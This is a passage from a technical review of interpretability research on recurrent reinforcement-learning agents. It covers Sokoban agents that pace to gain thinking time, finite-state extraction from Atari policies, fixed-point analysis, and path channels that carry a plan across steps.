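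To find out whether the agent's plan improves during cycles, the researchers compared steps in cycles with steps from other episodes at the same time-step. The F1 scores are for the probe that predicts box pushes:

| Measure | Cycles | Matched steps outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at the start of the cycle, hard levels | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Gain in F1 per step, hard levels | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
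| Gain in F1 per step, medium levels | 1.40 points | 0.84 points |
| Growth of the plan per step, hard levels | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The agent tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster while it paces. The difference between the two rates of improvement is less certain on hard levels, where both margins of error are 0.15 points, than on medium levels, where they are 0.06 and 0.04.

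Plans may improve faster during cycles because they start out worse. On hard levels, plans at the start of a cycle are 48.9 points short of a perfect F1 score and close about 2.0% of that gap per step. The matched plans are 31.9 points short and close about 1.9% per step. Levels with cycles may also be harder, since the researchers matched the steps by time, not difficulty. Matching them by initial F1 as well would show whether plans improve unusually fast during cycles.

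A complete cycle can show that computation builds up even without the comparison with other steps. No box moves during a cycle, so the correct labels for future pushes stay the same, and the board at the end is identical to the board at the start. A stateless network's plan would have the same F1 at both points, so if the agent's plan is better after the cycle, the improvement must have come through the carried state.

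### Replacing the circles with waiting

If the agent paces because it needs more time to think, adding thinking steps before it acts should stop the pacing. Six thinking steps at the start of the episode eliminated about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps, and about 60% for the DRC(1,1).

When the agent was about to walk in a circle for N steps, the researchers also tried giving it N thinking steps instead. In 82% of cases, it then started no new cycle during the next N steps. On at least 60% of levels, it followed exactly the same path for at least 30 steps as it had after the original cycle. The median solution to an ordinary training level is only 30 steps long. Standing still therefore had much the same effect on the agent as walking in a circle, which suggests that the walk itself served no purpose. Repeating the experiment with fewer than N thinking steps would help show how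 much the amount of time matters. If one step worked as well as N, the agent might have needed only a small disturbance to break out of the circle.

In a third experiment, the researchers trained new agents that could choose to wait. The penalty for moving was always 0.1, while the penalty for waiting was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1. Agents waited more when the penalty for waiting was smaller, but the total number of steps they spent waiting or walking in circles stayed roughly constant. We would expect this if the agents needed a certain amount of time and chose the least penalized way to get it. However, an agent with nothing useful to do would also prefer the action with the smaller penalty. The agents also differed in skill, with success rates between about 60% and 70%.

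Whether an agent benefits from extra steps before it acts depends on the level. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) analyses agents that can take "thought actions", which change their internal state but not their environment. It concludes that such an agent should stop thinking when another thought action would raise its expected reward by less than the delay would lower it.

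By a rough calculation, a Sokoban agent that paused to think on every ordinary level would lose reward unless thinking also shortened its solutions considerably. The agent receives 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each of the four boxes, and step penalties add up to at most 12 over a 120-step episode, so solving a level instead of failing it is worth at most 26. The agent already solves 99.3% of ordinary levels. Even if six thinking steps let it solve all the others, they would add less than 0.2 to its average reward and incur 0.6 in step penalties. The agent could still gain by pausing only when its plan was unfinished.

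Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suspect that their agent learned to gain time by pacing. The benefit of forced thinking appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. It then grew on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent found those levels easier and had learned when to pace. If so, the gain from forced thinking understates how much the agent relies on accumulated computation, because the agent already takes some of the time it needs without the forced steps.

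Some cycles are probably accidents, since about a quarter of the early ones remained after six thinking steps. The agent also walks in circles until time runs out when it has made a level unsolvable, and the researchers excluded these cycles from the experiment with a lower penalty for waiting. The agent doesn't seem to represent that it is pacing. A probe trained to detect cycles reached an F1 of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. Pacing can still be useful without such a representation, because training only has to favour moves that delay a commitment while the plan is incomplete.

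### Recovering from a blank start

The agent starts every episode with a blank state, so it has the least time to prepare for its first move. Thinking steps before that move may help because the network's units need several updates to reach their usual values. If that is the reason, the agent might benefit little from accumulated computation later in the episode.

The units' need for time to settle is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the number of thinking steps required in the corridor levels depends so regularly on the corridor's length. Replacing cycles with waiting also gives the agent thinking time after the first move, when its state is no longer blank. But most cycles start so early that the published averages provide little information about the rest of the episode. Separate results for cycles that start after, say, step 10 would be more informative.

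Another limitation is that a frozen board is unusual for the agent. In ordinary play, the scene changes after nearly every step, and the agent has to update its plan as it moves. An agent could refine a plan well while the board is still but lose much of it whenever something moves. The agent's unfamiliarity with frozen boards could also explain why very long pauses sometimes hurt its performance. Pacing is closer to ordinary play because the agent keeps moving, although the boxes stay where they are.

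Resetting the state in the middle of an episode would separate these explanations. The investigator would stop the agent at least ten steps into a level that it can still solve, then continue from the same board under different conditions:

| State at that point | Thinking steps | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Carried | None | How well the agent normally does from here |
| Carried | n | Whether extra time still helps once the state is no longer blank |
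| Blank | None | How much the agent loses without its carried state |
| Blank | n | How long it takes to make up the loss |
| From another level | n | Whether a state with normal values but the wrong contents recovers sooner than a blank one |

If an agent starting with a blank state needs the same number of thinking steps to catch up on every board, the network's units probably just need to settle. If the number increases with the length of the remaining solution, the agent is rebuilding a plan. Starting with a state from another level should help if settling is the main problem, but it could slow the agent down if it has to remove the old plan first.

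If extra steps in the middle of an episode didn't help an agent with its carried state, but an agent with a blank state needed several to catch up, then the benefit of extra steps at the start would come from the blank state. This would still be evidence of reuse if the agent with the blank state took longer to catch up on boards with more left to plan, because the agent with the carried state would have done that planning at earlier steps and kept the result.

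## Explaining how the state is stored and updated

If an agent carries a plan from one step to the next, some part of the network must store the plan, some connections must write it, and others must turn it into actions. A measurement, such as the gain from thinking steps, gives the size of an effect on particular levels. A mechanism, which is an account of these parts, also predicts the effect of cutting a certain connection and how the agent will behave on a new kind of level, so it can be shown to be wrong in more ways.

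### Turning a policy into a finite-state machine

An early approach was to replace the network with a Moore machine small enough to read. A Moore machine has a finite set of states, each labelled with an action, and a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and observation. The table shows how the policy uses its memory. If each observation always leads to the same state, whatever the previous state, the policy doesn't use its memory. If the next state depends only on the current one, the policy is "open-loop": it plays a fixed sequence of actions and doesn't use its observations.

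Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extracted such machines from GRU agents:

1. Train two autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. One compresses the hidden state and the other compresses the features of the current image. Each compressed unit can only be −1, 0 or 1.
2. Insert the autoencoders into the connections that carry the state and the features, and fine-tune the network if it plays worse.
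3. Run the network and record which compressed state follows which.
4. Merge equivalent states with a standard algorithm.

On small artificial tasks with known solutions, the method found the smallest correct machine in 11 of 12 trials. Koul and colleagues then applied it to six Atari games. Their smallest machine for Pong had three states and got the maximum score of 21. Each observation led to the same state regardless of the previous state, so they concluded that the policy needed no memory. The Bowling machines had 24 to 33 states but only one observation symbol, so that policy was open-loop. In Breakout, the score fell from 773 to 423 even with the best machine, because the autoencoders reconstructed rare situations badly. For example, the extracted machine didn't press the button that continues the game after the first board.

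Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Pong. They examined the machines before merging and looked for decision points, the states where the observation affects what comes next. After simplification, one Pong machine had a single decision point, at the start of each round. The agent then chose one of three routines based on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position. When they removed all but one routine, the agent still scored 21. They reduced their policies for all seven Atari games to fixed sequences in this way without lowering the score.

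Before merging, another Pong machine had 383 states and no decision points, so it was open-loop. Merging reduced it to three states, all of them decision points.

Both descriptions can fit because these versions of the games were deterministic. If the same actions always produce the same images, the time-step determines the image, and a policy can rely on either. The network's memory and observation always match in ordinary play, so we can't see what it would do if they didn't. Before merging, Koul and colleagues' three-state machine had 373 states and 372 observation symbols, which gives a table of about 139,000 entries. Near-identical games probably fill in only a small fraction of them. The merging algorithm, which Paull and Unger published in 1959, is designed for incomplete tables and can fill the missing entries with whatever values give the smallest machine. The result therefore shows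 that an agent could play this version of Pong without memory, but not that this agent did. Swapping in a hidden state from another moment of the game would directly test whether this agent used its memory.

Removing routines has a similar limit. Danesh and colleagues compare the Pong agent to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is odd or even. The choice depends on the temperature, but the driver gains nothing by checking it.

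Randomness forces a policy to use its observations, but it also makes the state machines harder to interpret. For CartPole, Danesh and colleagues found a four-state machine that got a perfect score and mostly switched between pushing left and right according to the pole's speed and angle. For a lunar lander, one machine had 1,387 states, and pruning left 184 of its 195 decision points. In Atari games with added randomness, different episodes produced mostly different states.

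Later work uses extraction to check policies formally. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two ways to extract a controller that matches a recurrent policy's decisions as closely as possible. One applies an existing algorithm to recorded observations and actions. The resulting controller may summarise the policy's behaviour well, but it can't show how the network stores information, because the algorithm doesn't use the hidden state.

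### Fixed points and other attractors

Fixed-point analysis leaves the network as it is and finds where its state would settle if the observation stopped changing. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) traces the method to Sussillo and Barak, who searched for states h that minimise

q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x) − h‖²,

where F is the recurrent update and x is a constant input. At a fixed point, q is zero. The derivative of F at that point shows whether small disturbances shrink or grow.

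A single unit with the update h_t = tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t) shows how this analysis can explain memory. With no input, the unit has fixed points at 0, 0.96 and −0.96. A small disturbance doubles at each step near 0 but shrinks to about a sixth of its size near the other two. The unit can therefore hold one bit, such as which way a signpost pointed, for as long as its input stays small. A large enough input replaces the bit. If the unit is at −0.96, an input of 1 for one step moves it only to −0.72, and it then returns to −0.96. An input of 3 moves it to 0.80, and it then settles at 0.96. An agent in the Endless T-Maze would need new cues to overwrite the stored bit in this way.

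*Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues, 2025) found a similar arrangement in plain recurrent networks trained with PPO. The networks received two noisy signals and a cue indicating which one mattered. After a delay, they had to choose between two answers. In trained networks, each answer had its own stable fixed point. While the signals lasted, the state moved to a position on a surface that represented their strengths. It stayed there during the delay, then moved to one of the two fixed points. During training, accuracy rose above chance at about the time the two fixed points appeared.

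Fixed points were only part of the mechanism. With a constant signal, the PPO networks often oscillated persistently, especially when the signal was weak, whereas networks that learned from correct answers nearly always settled. A search for states with q = 0 would miss these oscillations and the repeating loops that Li and colleagues found in other recurrent agents. Kononov and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration in reinforcement learning. But the two kinds of training also differ in other ways, such as how noisy their gradients are, so exploration may not be the cause.

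An agent's observation also rarely stays constant for long. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) examines an image classifier whose fixed point moves with each pass of its inner loop. On average, the state was 5.9 away from the previous pass's fixed point and 41.4 away from the current one, so it lagged behind the moving fixed point. The classifier also had only one fixed point for each input, and the state reached it even when it started from another image's state. A network like this can carry earlier work only until its state reaches the fixed point, so the fixed points themselves would show no memory.

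Fixed-point analysis also doesn't show what the state represents. Beliefs are the usual candidate, but *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) proposes that the state could represent how much the best achievable value would change if the environment's state were slightly different. In theory, a hidden state can encode this quantity in a form that a linear probe could read, so an investigator who can calculate it for a task could probe for it as well as for beliefs.

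### A plan stored as paths

The most detailed mechanism so far comes from the DRC(3,3), the Sokoban agent whose plans researchers had already decoded with probes. In their study of path channels, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of its hidden state:

| Group | Channels | What high activation at a square represents |
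|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The agent will push a box from here in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will move from here in the channel's direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unclear |

The 59 channels in the first three groups are the path channels. Some take negative values where others take positive ones, and many are shifted a square or two relative to the board, which an investigator has to correct for.

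Editing the box-movement channels changed the agent's action to at least one of the possible alternatives in 86.3% of cases, only slightly more often than edits based on the earlier probe. The improvement over probe-based edits was much larger for the agent's own movement. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Edits to the next-action channels worked at least 98.9% of the time, but those channels come just before the action, so this result provides little evidence about memory.

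### How the network writes and corrects a path

The network builds paths with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square. Some kernels respond to the image and activate path channels beside boxes, targets and the agent. Plan-extension kernels act on the hidden state. If a channel represents "push right" at one square, a plan-extension kernel activates the same channel at the next square to the right. Separate kernels extend paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The kernels for turning a corner are weaker than those for going straight, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

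Walls, boxes and targets add negative values that stop a path from growing through them. The extension kernels also spread these negative values back along the path, which erases the section that led to the obstacle and lets another route grow. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues found cases on 512 levels where part of a path had faded next to a negative value, and made that value positive. This prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, which represent moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead, but in only 48.9% of cases in short-term channels, where negative values have other uses.

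One of those uses is competition, in which short-term channels that represent different directions at the same square suppress each other and the most active one stays active. On a level with two equally good routes, one route normally disappeared within a few steps. After the researchers removed the kernels that connect "down" and "right", both routes remained active.

The network also has to delete each move after the agent makes it. When the next image arrives, kernels detect the agent and the boxes in their new positions and cancel the completed move, while the rest of the path can stay as it is.

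Most of the plan seems to pass from step to step through the LSTM's output h rather than the cell state, where one might expect to find long-term memory. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of every step lowered the solve rate by 21.3%, and doing the same to the forget gate lowered it by 2.7%. The network thus seems to keep a path mainly by writing it again on each pass. When h was replaced with its average, the agent solved no levels. Disruption from the replacement itself probably contributed to this failure, since the agent did much better in a more careful test described below.

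### Following one stored move

Sometimes two boxes have to pass through the same square in different directions. Suppose that the agent will push one box to the right from a square and later push another box down from it. The two moves would compete if short-term channels represented both, so a long-term channel holds the second one:

1. Before the first push, a short-term channel represents "right" at the square and a long-term channel represents "down".
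2. The long-term channel feeds into a short-term channel for "down". But the channel for "right" keeps that channel's input gate nearly closed, so "down" stays inactive there.
3. The agent pushes the first box to the right. The new image cancels "right" at that square.
4. The input gate opens, and the short-term channel for "down" becomes active. The second move can now influence what the agent does next.

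Taufeeque and colleagues worked this out by averaging the contributions to each gate over many squares where a push to the right came before a push down. These averages show that the signals change at the right times, but not that each connection is necessary. Cutting the connection from "right" to the gate should make "down" appear too early. Cutting the connection from the long-term channel should delay "down", unless another short-term channel for "down", which also contributes after the first push, can replace the long-term channel.

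In the first step of this sequence, the long-term channel might still represent "down" because it kept the move from earlier steps. But both boxes are visible throughout, so the network might also work the move out again from each new board.

### Removing only what came from earlier steps

Taufeeque and colleagues addressed this question with what they call a single-step cache ablation. It replaces selected channels without setting them to values that the network would never produce:

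1. At each environment step, take the previous observation and run the network on it once, starting from zero.
2. Copy the resulting values of the selected channels into the carried state, and leave the other channels alone.
3. Let the network process the current observation and act as usual.

This is a window ablation with m = 2 that affects only some of the channels. The selected channels keep what the network can work out from the previous board, but lose anything that took longer to build up. These are the results on medium-difficulty levels:

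| Channels replaced | Drop in solve rate | Implied solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.6% |
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% ± 2.8 | 32% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% ± 1.9 | 69% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% ± 2.4 | 45% |

The drops are almost certainly relative to the original solve rate, not percentage points. The ICLR version describes them as drops "compared to the original network", and elsewhere reports a 100% drop when the agent solved no levels, whereas an absolute drop couldn't exceed 76.6 points. The last column assumes the drops are relative.

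Replacing 37 path channels did about four times as much damage as replacing the 37 others, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. Since the agent can see the whole board, replacing the path channels must have removed computation from earlier steps rather than information the agent couldn't otherwise get. This is the best evidence so far that particular parts of an agent's state carry a plan from one step to the next.

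The size of the effect is less certain, because the replaced channels may not match the ones left alone. In the middle of an episode, the replaced channels contain a rough plan like those the network makes at the start, while the others reflect a mature one. This combination is rare in ordinary play. The mismatch should be worst when 37 random path channels are replaced, because the other 22 still hold parts of the old plan. Those 37 are 63% of the path channels, but replacing them caused 72% of the full drop. If the channels duplicated one another, the remaining 22 should have limited the drop.

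Taufeeque and colleagues' residual network, which has no memory, solved 59.4% of the medium set, well above the 32% for the DRC without its stored paths. The residual network has more than twice as many weights, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is another reason for caution because it suggests that disruption may account for some of the drop.

Some failures may also come from walking in circles. The intact agent can leave a circle because its plan improves while it walks. An agent whose path channels depend only on the last two boards may return to the same position with the same plan and repeat the circle until time runs out. That would still show that the agent relies on its memory, but the failure would have a different cause from pushing a box the wrong way.

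It is unclear from the method description whether the unselected channels also start from zero when the network processes the previous observation. If they don't, they could pass older parts of the plan into the replacement values. It is also unclear whether the researchers replaced the cell state as well as h. If they didn't, some of the old plan may have survived in the cell state. In either case, the ablation would remove less than it seems to.

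Replacing all 96 channels at once would remove the mismatch, because every part of the state would then come from the same two boards. Rebuilding the path channels from three, four or more recent boards would show how much history they need.

A smaller experiment, on a single level, did not need repeated replacements. Taufeeque and colleagues designed the level with one route of 7 squares and another of 13, then wrote most of both routes into the hidden state before the first step. When each written route was two squares short of completion, the network chose the longer one. The network usually finds the shortest route, and the board showed both, so the choice must have come from the hidden state it received.

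### Search or gradual refinement

Researchers disagree about what to call this process. In their earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't do this. They hadn't found several plans represented at once or a value for each plan, and thought the network might instead refine a single plan with heuristics. Bush and colleagues, who studied a separately trained DRC, saw a strong resemblance to "parallelized bidirectional search", but also suggested that the agent refines its plan from layer to layer.

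The path-channel study is closer to Bush and colleagues' view. It describes the agent as implementing bidirectional search, although its abstract uses the more cautious phrase "bidirectional planning-like algorithm". The study shows two routes active at the same time and a mechanism that chooses between them. This settles part of the disagreement by showing that the network generates competing partial plans.

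It is less clear whether the network evaluates the paths. Taufeeque and colleagues compare activation in the path channels to a Q-function, because targets strengthen a path and obstacles weaken it. But activation doesn't measure the reward a path will bring. In the experiment with two partly drawn routes, the network chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one, even though every extra step incurs a penalty. When the longer route had three squares left to complete instead of two, the network chose the shorter one. It apparently selects whichever path connects first and most strongly. This normally favours short paths because paths grow only a little on each pass.

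"Competition between growing paths" is probably a better description than either term. It also predicts a weakness that an ordinary search program wouldn't have. On boards much larger than the training boards, the activation fades after 10 to 15 squares and the path never connects. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the agent solve winding levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, up from 15 by 15. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on a 40-by-40 level got stuck in a loop and activity elsewhere became chaotic.

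The choice of term affects a larger claim. Taufeeque and colleagues say that their agent shows that mesa-optimizers exist, since it plans internally and its learned values differ from the training reward. Someone who thinks an optimizer must compare predicted rewards could reject that claim and still accept every step of the mechanism. Under either definition, each pass extends or corrects paths left by the previous one, so the agent reuses computation.

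### How far one Sokoban agent can stand for others

The mechanism isn't specific to one training run. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC(3,3) networks and labelled their channels automatically. In each network, 28 to 36 channels predicted movements, and two to five of these were long-term. All four networks had plan-extension kernels, and most had clear competition between directions. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with the manual ones, with an F1 of 73.7%. The replication covered the channels and kernels, but not the cache ablation or the transfer from long-term to short-term channels.

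All five networks suit this solution unusually well because their state is laid out like the board and they use the same weights at every square. A kernel that extends a path by one square therefore works anywhere on the board. An ordinary LSTM keeps its state as a plain list of numbers, so it would have to learn separately how each square connects to its neighbours. The ordinary LSTM that Guez and colleagues tested on Sokoban didn't benefit from thinking steps, which suggests that it hadn't learned anything equivalent.

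Competition between alternatives may be more general. Kononov and colleagues' networks have no spatial layout, yet their units also formed groups whose members excite each other and inhibit the opposing group. Path channels seem less likely to appear in such networks. In a robot or a language model, a plan might be spread over many units, with no single channel to inspect.

Even for this agent, the account doesn't explain how the agent decides to leave one box and work on another, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change the plan for no apparent reason.

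The procedure should transfer to other agents better than the particular channels. An investigator could look for units whose values persist while the relevant part of the plan is unchanged, find the connections that write and read them, and predict the effect of cutting each connection. A natural next case would be a DRC trained on mazes with moving doors. Its state would still match the map, but when a door closed, it would have to erase a route that was correct one step earlier.
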